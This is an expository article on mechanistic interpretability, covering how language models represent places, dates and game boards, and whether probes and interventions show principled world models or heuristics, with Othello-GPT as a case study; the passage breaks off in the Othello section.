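# How Language Models Organise What They Know About the World, and Whether That Predicts How They Handle New Cases

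## What it means for knowledge to be organised by principles or by patterns

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When asked whether Oslo or Milan is further north, a current model correctly answers "Oslo", but the answer does not reveal how the network arrived at it. The network may store a latitude for each city and compare the two. It may have learned a rougher association, that Norwegian places are north of Italian ones. Or its training text may have included this exact comparison. These three mechanisms give the same answers to familiar questions but different answers to unfamiliar ones. How far people can rely on a model outside the conditions of its tests therefore depends partly on whether its knowledge rests on principles that cover whole classes of cases or on many narrow patterns that cover the cases in its training text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability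 investigate this by reading, editing and tracing the numbers that a network computes.

### What the network computes

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its training consists of predicting the next token over an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another, to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. Nobody enters latitudes or rules of geography into the network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a philosophical survey of the field, that we can infer little from the training task about the method a network ends up with.

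As a trained network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. At each token position they form a vector (a list of numbers) that starts as an encoding of the token alone. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs. Attention layers bring information from earlier positions to the current one, so the vector at the end of the question can include information about both Oslo and Milan. MLPs work on one position at a time, combining what is already there and adding associated information, such as the country a city belongs to. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

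A feature is a direction in a model's activation space that represents some property of the input or the world. The further an activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Beckmann and Queloz's main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model in which Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. This feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers to unrelated questions, including one about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

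Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap a little. This is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. If two directions are 85 degrees apart instead of 90, a full activation of one produces an activation of about 0.09 (the cosine of the angle) on the other. This does little harm as long as the two properties seldom occur together. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working hypothesis that later research may overturn. A circuit is the subset of a network's components that produces a given behaviour.

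### Three ways to compare two cities

Suppose there are 100 cities, five in each of 20 countries. They form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Suppose the training text contains the right answer for 4,000 of these pairs, picked at random, and leaves out the other 950.

A network could memorise the 4,000 answers. It would then get every training pair right but do no better than chance on the other 950, even on pairs whose cities had each appeared in dozens of training comparisons.

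It could instead store which country usually lies further north for each of the 190 pairs of countries. This rule can't order two cities in the same country, but only 200 pairs, about 4 percent of the total, are of that kind. If no two countries overlapped in latitude, the rule would get the other 4,750 pairs right and half of the 200 by luck, for a score of 98 percent. It would do about as well on the 950 unseen pairs as on the trained ones. Real countries do overlap, so a real score would be lower. For example, most of Canada lies north of Italy, yet Milan (45.5° N) lies north of Toronto (43.7° N).

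Or the network could store the latitude of each of the 100 cities and subtract one from another to compare them. It would then handle trained pairs, unseen pairs and pairs within one country in the same way. But it could get close pairs wrong if the stored latitudes are imprecise. With an error of half a degree, it may place Madrid (40.4° N) north of New York (40.7° N).

A new town, whose country and latitude are given in a sentence of some later training text, would form 100 new pairs with the old cities. The memorised table contains none of them. The country rule covers 95, and the other five must be guessed. Stored latitudes cover all 100 with only one new number, provided that training has put the number where the comparison reads it. A network may be able to reproduce the sentence about the town without having stored anything the comparison can use.

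A network could also combine methods, using memorised answers for famous pairs, country rules for most others, and approximate latitudes as a fallback.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test a machine-learning system by splitting the available data at random, training the system on one part and testing it on the other. The test data is new to the system but in-distribution, meaning it is of the same kind as the training data. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe how this was the standard test in language processing for decades, and how systems that scored well on it repeatedly failed elsewhere.

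The country rule shows why. It scores 98 percent on held-out pairs, so a random split cannot distinguish it from stored latitudes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the same problem with a simple image network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could solve this task by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position, and all three rules pass a held-out test. The researchers discovered that it had learned position only when they moved the shapes and its accuracy dropped to the level of guessing.

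An input is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in some respect, and the phrase means little until one says in which. With the cities, at least five kinds are worth keeping apart:

- New entities, such as a town that appears in none of the training comparisons.
- A new format: the same two cities, but in a row of a spreadsheet instead of a sentence.
- Greater length, such as ten cities to sort after training on pairs.
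- New combinations of familiar parts. Training covers comparisons of cities and, separately, questions about capitals, and the test asks whether Norway's capital lies north of Italy's.
- Reversed correlations, where the test consists only of pairs like Toronto and Milan, for which the usual cue points the wrong way.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used strings of letters to control exactly which combinations were new. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. They trained small transformers from scratch on three of the four ways to apply two operations in a row, then tested them on the fourth. The three training sequences included both operations. The models reproduced the whole worked solution in every case for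 those sequences, but in only 0.01 percent of cases for the new one.

Whether an input is unfamiliar to a network, in length or in the other ways, depends on which parts of the input the network's mechanism takes in. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sorts problems by the number of tokens needed to work them out and trains two types of model on problems below 595 tokens. Both types were nearly perfect on held-out problems below that line. Above it, the type that writes out its working as a single chain became much less accurate, while the type that breaks a problem into separate subproblems stayed accurate over most of the range, because each subproblem was still of a familiar size.

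Success on one kind of unfamiliar input is also poor evidence of success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them throughout training on seven datasets from other sources. For each dataset, they measured how much better or worse a model did than its in-distribution score would predict, then checked whether these differences rose and fell together across datasets. They did for some pairs of datasets but moved in opposite directions for others, and a pair that moved together in one model could diverge in another. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on one dataset, scored 86.0 percent on a closely related dataset and 49.7 percent, which is chance level, on a set of reworded sentences. The study covers a single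 task, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had already seen some of the test sets.

That last worry applies to commercial models in general, because they are trained on so much text that hardly anyone can say with confidence what is new to them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model on machine-written children's stories, which are expected to contain no spelling mistakes, so a misspelt word should be new to the model. The difficulty of knowing what is new to a commercial model is one reason so much of the evidence comes from small models with known training data.

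### What counts as a world model

People who say a network has learned a principle often say it has a "world model", a term with several meanings. In robotics and video generation, it usually refers to a separate system that predicts what will happen next, often after a given action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a rule for choosing actions can count as one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says the variety of usage "conceals as much as it reveals".

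*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition of a world model inside a language model that an experimenter can check. The world W (the cities and their positions) gives rise to an input X (the text of the question) through some process α. The network's first layers, f₁, turn X into activations Z, and its later layers, f₂, turn Z into the output Y. A world model M is a simplified picture of W, here the two latitudes, that can be obtained in two ways with the same result. One is to get M directly from the world by a simple description φ₁, such as looking up the latitudes in an atlas. The other is to turn the world into text, run the text through the first layers, and read M from the activations with a simple function g. In symbols, φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

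The definition requires g to be simple because, with no limit on g, almost any network would qualify: g could do the computation itself. Researchers often require g to be linear, meaning a weighted sum of the activations. The definition also excludes some programs that perform perfectly. For example, a program could give the next position in tic-tac-toe without error by looking it up in a table of all move sequences, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

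Li and colleagues then add conditions that rule out trivial ways to qualify. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could have read it directly from the input. This condition is hard to meet for geography, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map. A world model is *emergent* if it cannot be read directly from the output. Latitudes inside a network that compares cities would count, because the answer "Oslo" reveals neither city's latitude, but latitudes inside a network trained to state them would not. A world model is *causal* if the later layers use it, in the sense that M predicts at least some aspect of the output. It is *local* if all this holds only for some inputs, which they suspect is the most that anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

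A world model is an internal representation that mirrors the structure of some domain and that the network uses to produce its outputs. The second condition, the causal one, is essential for questions about new cases. If a network's activations encode latitudes but its answers come from rules about countries, the latitudes will not help it compare two Norwegian towns.

The definition does not include the ability to work out what would happen if something changed. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that ranks such abilities. A look-up table answers a fixed set of questions. A map of the solar system also shows which planet is nearest the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a simulator can work out what would happen if the sun were heavier. Latitudes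 are a map, which is enough to answer the city question.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. The first is conceptual understanding, in which a network has, for example, one feature for Oslo that responds to the name, to "Norway's capital" and to both in other languages. The second, state-of-the-world understanding, links features into facts, such as Oslo's country or latitude, and in its stronger form updates them as a situation changes. The third, principled understanding, comes when a circuit replaces a collection of separate facts with a procedure that generates them. A network that had accurate latitudes but no general way to compare them would have reached only the second level.

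### Heuristics and the three positions

A heuristic is a simple cue or local rule that is often right without fully implementing the correct rule. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) use the term in this way in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, and they also make precise what it means to combine heuristics: a weighted sum of cues predicts the model's preference. For cities A and B the sum might be

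score(A, B) = w₁ × (country cue) + w₂ × (climate cue) + w₃ × (memorised pair) + …

with A as the answer when the score is positive. A bag of heuristics is a mechanism of this kind, which reaches its answer by adding up many cues and has no single general procedure. When the cues agree, it is right. When they conflict, it makes errors that someone who knows the weights could forecast.

Researchers disagree about how much of a language model works like this. Mitchell cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as a proponent of the view that predicting text yields a world model, which he describes as "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and of people. She places the computer scientists Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun among those who instead credit the models' success mainly to approximate retrieval from a vast memorised store. In a 2022 survey, language-processing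 researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

A less dismissive version of the sceptical view holds that combined heuristics are all a network contains and all it needs, however capable it becomes. This is somewhat plausible because dozens of attention heads and thousands of MLP units add to the same residual stream in parallel, and training rewards the right next token, whatever produced it. Beckmann and Queloz point out that people look for a few simple principles partly because their working memory is small, a limit that doesn't apply to networks. They also mention that a common training penalty on large weights pushes networks the other way, towards compact solutions.

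The philosopher Ben Levinstein takes a middle view in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*. He thinks that language models do build world models, but only partial ones, which he describes as "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", and that these operate alongside shallower heuristics. Li and colleagues allow for the same mixture, since real networks satisfy their equations only approximately and heuristics could account for part of what the networks do.

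### Why the opposition is one of degree

A heuristic can be completely general. For example, the rule that the sum of two odd numbers is even uses almost no information about the numbers, yet it holds for numbers of any length.

A principle can also consist of nothing but local rules. Suppose that a network has no subtraction and only crude detectors, one for each whole degree t from −89 to 89, each of which registers whether a city lies north of t. Let [a > t] be 1 if city A lies north of t and 0 otherwise, and likewise for B. Then the sum over all t of

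[a > t] − [b > t]

counts the whole degrees between the two cities, with a plus sign if A is the northern one. For Oslo (59.9° N) and Milan it comes to 14. No single detector compares latitudes, yet the 179 together do, to within a degree.

If the network had no detectors above 59, as might happen when few training cities lie further north, Reykjavik (64.1° N) and Oslo would set off exactly the same detectors. The sum would be zero, and the network's answer would be no better than chance. Most comparisons elsewhere would be unaffected. One could describe this network as a principle with a limited range or as a bag of heuristics with good coverage, and both descriptions predict the same errors.

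This also exposes a weakness in the claim that a model uses only heuristics. If the number of heuristics is unlimited, no finding could count against the claim, because any computation can be broken down into simple pieces, as a pocket calculator can be broken down into logic gates. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies how many heuristics there are, what information each one uses, and on which inputs their sum should give the wrong answer.

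### Four tools

To study the mechanism, researchers often begin with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. For latitude, they could record the activation vector x for each of 80 cities, fit weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is close to the true latitude, and check the fit on 20 other cities. An intervention changes activations during a run to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Researchers can ablate (remove) part of the activations, such as the latitude direction, or patch it by substituting activations recorded for another city, such as Cairo. If the model then answers that Milan is farther north than Oslo, that is some evidence that latitude is a causal variable, meaning an intermediate quantity in a proposed algorithm that has been located in the activations and shown by intervention to affect the output.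 Circuit analysis traces the computation through particular heads and MLP units, while a behavioural test examines only questions and answers.

| Tool | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain latitude in an easily readable form | That the network uses it; a powerful probe may also have learned the task by itself |
| Intervention | A change to the latitude direction changes the answer as predicted | That nothing else contributes, or that the same holds for inputs of another kind |
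| Circuit analysis | Which components produce the answer on the questions studied, and by what steps | That the same components are at work on other questions |
| Behavioural test | How often the model is right on a stated kind of new input | Which mechanism is responsible, since several can give the same answers |

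## Reading places, dates and states out of a model's activations

### How to fit and score a linear probe

To fit a probe for the positions of places, a researcher runs each place name through the model and records the residual-stream vector at the name's last token, at one chosen layer. In Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, that vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors for n places form a table A with n rows and 4,096 columns, and the true latitudes and longitudes form a table Y with n rows and two columns. The probe is a set of weights W that turns each row of A into an estimate of the matching row of Y. Ridge regression, the usual method, chooses the weights by this formula:

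Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the total squared error of the estimates. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with 4,096 weights per coordinate could otherwise fit patterns that hold only for the places in the table. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher chooses λ by leaving out one training place at a time, predicting its coordinates with a probe fitted to the others, and keeping the value that gives the smallest errors.

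The probe's score on held-out places is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a true value, ŷ is the probe's estimate and ȳ is the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. If latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the typical error is 7.5 degrees at an R² of 0.91 and about 18 degrees at an R² of 0.50.

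A readout's score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even an untrained network can yield a fairly good score. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear readout of the positions of Manhattan street intersections scored 0.988 on a trained network and about 0.5 on a network with random weights.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

An early study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), found limited geographic information in the vectors for city and country names. The larger models did best, and the largest tested had 345 million weights.

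Gurnee and Tegmark repeated the exercise in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), with models up to 200 times that size and with far more names. They used Llama-2 at three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) and Pythia, a family of smaller open models. Their six datasets held 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States, 19,838 in New York City, 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with release dates, and 28,389 newspaper headlines with publication dates.

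The probes worked well on most of these. For the 70-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.91 for world places, 0.86 for the United States, 0.84 for historical figures, 0.89 for songs, films and books, and 0.75 for headlines. New York City was the exception at 0.36, perhaps because most of its schools and bus stations are obscure. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network of 256 units raised R² only slightly (from 0.91 to 0.93 for world places), which suggests that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the information. Asking the model for the coordinates before giving it the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

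Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could produce a convincing map like this even if the model had no coordinates, only one feature for each country. The probe could weight each country's feature by that country's average latitude and longitude, which would place every city at the centre of its country. The map's geometry would then come from the coordinates the researcher supplied rather than from the model.

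To check this, they removed one country at a time from the probe's training data and tested the probe on it. For each place, they measured error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Chance is 0.5. For the 70-billion model, removing the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. For a missing borough of New York, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, not far from chance. For historical figures from a missing century, it hardly changed (0.115 to 0.119). In plots, the probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. They took this as weak evidence for real coordinates, but conceded that a hierarchy of regional features, some larger and some smaller than countries, could produce the same pattern.

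They also looked for signs that the model uses this information, and found single units in Llama-2-7B whose weights resembled the probe's directions. One of these units tracked release dates. When they fixed its value while the model completed sentences such as "[book] by [author] was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for all three works they tried. Setting one space unit to zero worsened predictions most in sentences that called for a climate code. When they did the same to another space unit, the word most affected was usually "Europe". Such sentences can be completed from the region alone, without coordinates.

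In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected the interpretation, arguing that a correlation with space or time is not a causal model of either. An informal reproduction, *there is a globe in your llm*, got an average error of 535 miles with Llama-3-8B-Instruct after excluding about 7,000 places whose country the model could not name.

### How much of the map word vectors already contain

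Neither side had tested whether much simpler statistics would yield the same map on the same data. Barenholtz (2026) ran that comparison in *World Properties without World Models*, using static word embeddings. A static embedding gives each word a fixed vector that records which other words tend to appear near it in a large body of text, so no network has to process the name. In the widely used GloVe embedding, which has 300 numbers per word, the vector for "Canary Islands" is the average of the vectors for "canary" and "islands".

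Three such embeddings predicted the coordinates of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, and the historical figures' years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. The vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while the vectors for names of western places are closer to those for "purdue" and "anaheim". A weighted sum of many such associations gives a rough longitude.

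Averaged word vectors do not distinguish one London or John Adams from another. Barenholtz therefore added a second baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, which has one fixed vector per Wikipedia article, so its vectors represent the correct person or place. They cover 89 percent of the places and 63 percent of the figures. The results for those items are below.

| Representation | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Places: order within countries, r (latitude / longitude) | Deaths: R² | Deaths: median error |
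|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors nearly match Pythia-2.8B's R² for places and come close to Llama-2-7B's for years of death. The language models compare better on median error. Pythia's median error for places is half that of the article vectors. Their R² values can still be similar because R² squares the errors and so depends heavily on the largest ones.

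The within-country column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions after each country's average has been subtracted from both. This matters because country alone accounts for nearly all the variation in the data. Using the average position of a place's country as the prediction gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model tested. For years of death, predicting from the century alone gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. Barenholtz concludes that most of the language models' lead comes from sorting items into the right country or century, which richer word associations could also achieve, and that the lead is small within countries and centuries, where a map or timeline ought to help most.

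A supporting analysis in the same paper complicates this. Barenholtz subtracted from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a country label could linearly predict, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. The new probe's R² was practically zero, as expected, but it ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing whatever GloVe could still explain lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B therefore holds some information about position within countries that neither the country label nor averaged word vectors provide. An ordinary probe captures only part of it because getting the country right reduces the probe's error much more than getting the position within the country right.

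Barenholtz also ran a harder version of the missing-country test that left out whole continents. Every representation then did worse than guessing the mean position of the test places. R² ranged from −0.22 to −0.94 for the word vectors and the two language models, and was −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude with the article vectors. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2-7B's median longitude error was about 150 degrees, compared with 8 degrees under a random split. When one of five long periods was left out, the language models kept a small positive R² for year of death (0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2), while all the static vectors fell below zero. Gurnee and Tegmark's test with missing centuries was much easier because most of those centuries lay between ones in the probe's training data, whereas the earliest of the five periods ran from 935 BC to AD 1150, with nothing before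 it.

The longitude failure is weaker evidence against an internal map than it looks. If a network stored every place's exact position on a globe, a place on the equator at longitude φ would have the coordinates x = cos φ and y = sin φ, and longitude is not a weighted sum of these. The weighted sum, plus a constant, that is exactly right at 0, 90 and 150 degrees east puts a place at 75 degrees west at about 44 degrees east, an error of 119 degrees. A linear probe trained without places in the Americas can therefore fail on them because it is linear, even if the network stores their positions perfectly. This does not explain why the latitude predictions also failed, because latitude is close to a linear function of height above the plane of the equator.

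Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. The language models' lead could come from a more refined record of word associations or from something different in kind, and the comparison cannot fully separate the two. The article vectors also have an advantage, because each is already matched to the right person or place and because they come from Wikipedia, the main source of the place data. The largest model in the comparison is Llama-2-7B, a tenth the size of the largest that Gurnee and Tegmark probed. The baseline concerns only what a probe can read, so it has no bearing on interventions.

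### Do interventions answer the challenge?

If changing a model's internal coordinates changed its answers about places, word associations in the activations could not fully explain what the probe had found. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested this soon after the Llama-2 results on DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, two models with under 2 billion weights each. They trained probes for latitude and longitude, then adjusted the activations for a city's name to move the probe's estimate closer to the true location or further from it. The models got better at predicting words such as the city's country when the estimate moved closer, and worse when it moved away.

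This is evidence that something along the probe's directions affects the output. But a city's coordinates nearly determine its country, so an edit that improves the coordinates will probably also strengthen any country feature that the probe relies on. The model could then name the right country without using an internal map.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied relations between objects instead. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 household objects and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front, behind), and trained probes to recover the relation. Linear probes were right essentially every time. This is a weak result, because the sentence contains the relation as a word. A static vector for "above" would presumably identify it too, but they did not run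 that baseline. If it did, the representation would not count as learned under Li and colleagues' definition.

If the model has something like spatial axes, the activation for "diagonally above and to the right" should point in the same direction as the sum of the activations for "above" and "right". The direction of the diagonal activation differed from that of the sum by only 6 degrees on average after the activations were projected onto two principal dimensions, but by 67 degrees in the full activation space. The spatial arrangement therefore accounts for a small part of what the activations contain.

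The researchers added a relation's direction to the activations just before the model answered a question about where the object was. They counted a trial as a success when the answer named the relation they had added. This worked in 74 percent of 600 trials: every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 percent of the time for "right", 62 percent for "in front" and 5 percent for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but this does not explain why "behind" almost always failed.

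These interventions do not meet the challenge, because a direction that only made the word "above" more probable would pass the same test as one that changed the cup's position in the model's internal representation of the scene. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to steer the model towards "above" and then ask a question whose answer is not "above", such as whether the table is now below the cup, or whether a drip from the ceiling would hit the cup or the table first. Tehenan and colleagues did not report such a test.

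### Representations that a model holds without using

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models' activations mirror a structure and how well the same models can use it. They needed a structure that was new to the models, so they used a task that Park and colleagues introduced in 2025. Sixteen unrelated words are each assigned to one cell of a 4-by-4 grid. The prompt doesn't show the grid, only the sequence of words that a random walk visits as it moves between adjacent cells. "City" may be next to "wing" in one prompt and three steps away in another, so the models can't learn the layout from their training text.

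As the walk gets longer, the model's vectors for the words arrange themselves like the grid. One measure of this is

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. E falls when neighbouring words have similar vectors. A second measure is the correlation between distances in activation space and the number of steps on the grid. In general, both improved with longer walks in the four open models they studied, Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights and OLMo-2 with 13 billion.

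In the first experiment, the models had to give a valid next word for the walk. They did so reliably when the walk was in their own reply and they only had to continue it. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. In both cases, the grid was about equally clear in the activations.

The second experiment required the models to apply the layout. After the walk, the prompt gave several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two cells below it, and then a new word for the model to pair. Lepori and colleagues tested each combination of model, layout and rule on 1,000 random assignments of words. On the 4-by-4 grid, the models were right about 40 percent of the time, whether the rule was one cell down or two. For the one-cell rule, this is only slightly better than the 33 percent a model would score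 by picking any neighbour seen in the walk. That shortcut fails for the two-cell rule because those pairs never occur next to each other in the walk, so 40 percent suggests some limited use of the layout. On the other layouts, the models mostly did poorly.

Some models passed 75 percent on the same problems when the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Neither longer walks nor complete worked examples of the task helped. The words' vectors also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk, so part of the structure was lost where the task required it. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if one can decode it there but it does not affect the response, and they conclude that the grids were largely inert.

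Four reasoning models from 2025 also attempted the second task: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them another place to keep a layout. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy dropped sharply on the grids. Both Gemini models solved the problems almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid explicitly, and they could often recognise from a walk that the words were arranged in a grid. Cutting the chain short made Gemini Pro perform worse and sometimes made Flash perform better. Researchers outside the companies cannot inspect these models' activations, so the cause of the failures remains uncertain. Later models would need to be tested before the result could be applied to them.

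The open models may be continuing the walk without using the grid. Many transformers contain induction circuits, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Such a circuit can continue a walk but cannot find the word two cells down, and the grid in the activations might be a by-product of it. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that induction circuits explain only part of the behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on a grid and on a ring of 16 words, and averaged the difference between the activations for the two. Adding this difference to activations from new ring walks moved the predictions 45 percent of the way towards the grid's neighbours, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

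They also replaced the final position's activations from one kind of walk with those from the other. In late layers, this transferred nearly the whole preference, but that result is less informative because those activations already contain most of the next-word prediction, whichever mechanism produced it. They conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure both contribute. This is compatible with Lepori and colleagues' finding, since a representation may help a model continue a walk immediately and still be unavailable for a different task a few lines later.

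### What a good probe score implies about new cases

A probe's score on held-out places measures how well it extends from some names to others. If the score is high, the activations for a new name of a familiar kind probably contain the property in a simple form. Later layers could use it, since they also take weighted sums of the residual stream. The score does not measure how well the model will answer questions about the new place, and neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Barenholtz tested whether models answer better about the places that a probe locates well.

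A probe's score can overstate or understate how well the network can compare places. A network that stored only each town's country could support a probe with an R² of 0.96, yet it could not order two towns in the same country. A probe that fails on an unseen continent may have learned a poor conversion from the network's coordinates to degrees, even though the network compares places there correctly.

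Connecting decoding with generalisation would require questions whose answers differ depending on whether the model uses a map or word associations. Pairs of towns within one country are a natural choice. An experimenter could check whether the model's mistakes fall on the pairs that the probe puts in the wrong order, and whether shifting one town's latitude in the activations reverses the answer. Barenholtz proposes using descriptions that place something far from where its name and usual neighbours would suggest. The same questions arise for probes of board positions in game-playing models. There, an experimenter can change a single square and work out from the rules exactly which moves should become legal.

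## Changing the internal state in models of games and puzzles

In games and puzzles with fixed rules, a short program can compute the true position after every move and list every legal next move. Experimenters can therefore check a probe at each step and, after editing a network's internal state, compare all of its predictions with what the rules allow. Changing one disc on a board changes whether moves on several other squares are legal. An edit that only favoured one answer, as the edits for "above" may have done, would not produce that pattern.

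### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A player who cannot do this passes. Because a disc can change colour many times, the list of squares played does not directly show who owns each one.

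*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token. The network was not given the rules or the board, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to C5. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. On held-out games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time and the second's 5.17 percent, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

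To rule out memorised games as the explanation, the researchers trained another copy of the model without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. It still made errors only 0.02 percent of the time, so it did not need to have seen a game's opening in training. The test shows little beyond that, because C5 appears later in games with other openings, and different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

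They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes never got below 20 percent error. Probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7 percent error on activations from the best layer, compared with about 26 percent on a network with random weights.

Li and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the network's activations at the latest move until the probe classified the disc there as the other colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer because the network otherwise tended to restore the original colour.

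An example shows what such an edit should do. Suppose Black opens with C5 (letters are rows, numbers are columns). This flips the white disc on D5, so Black has C5, D4, D5 and E5, and White has only E4. White can play C4, C6 or E6. If an edit turns D5 white again, White's legal moves become B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. C6 is no longer legal because it relied on trapping a black disc on D5, and the three new moves use the white disc on D5 to trap its black neighbours. No real game contains this board, because after one move there are always four black discs and one white.

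Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to boards legal play can reach and 1,000 that led to boards it cannot. For each edit, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. Predictions without the edit averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. The edit reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. Each illegal move included displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at least 94 percent of the reachable cases and 97 percent of the unreachable cases must have had none.

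### The simpler code of "mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Earlier linear probes had high error because they were trained to find whether a disc was black or white. That error had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

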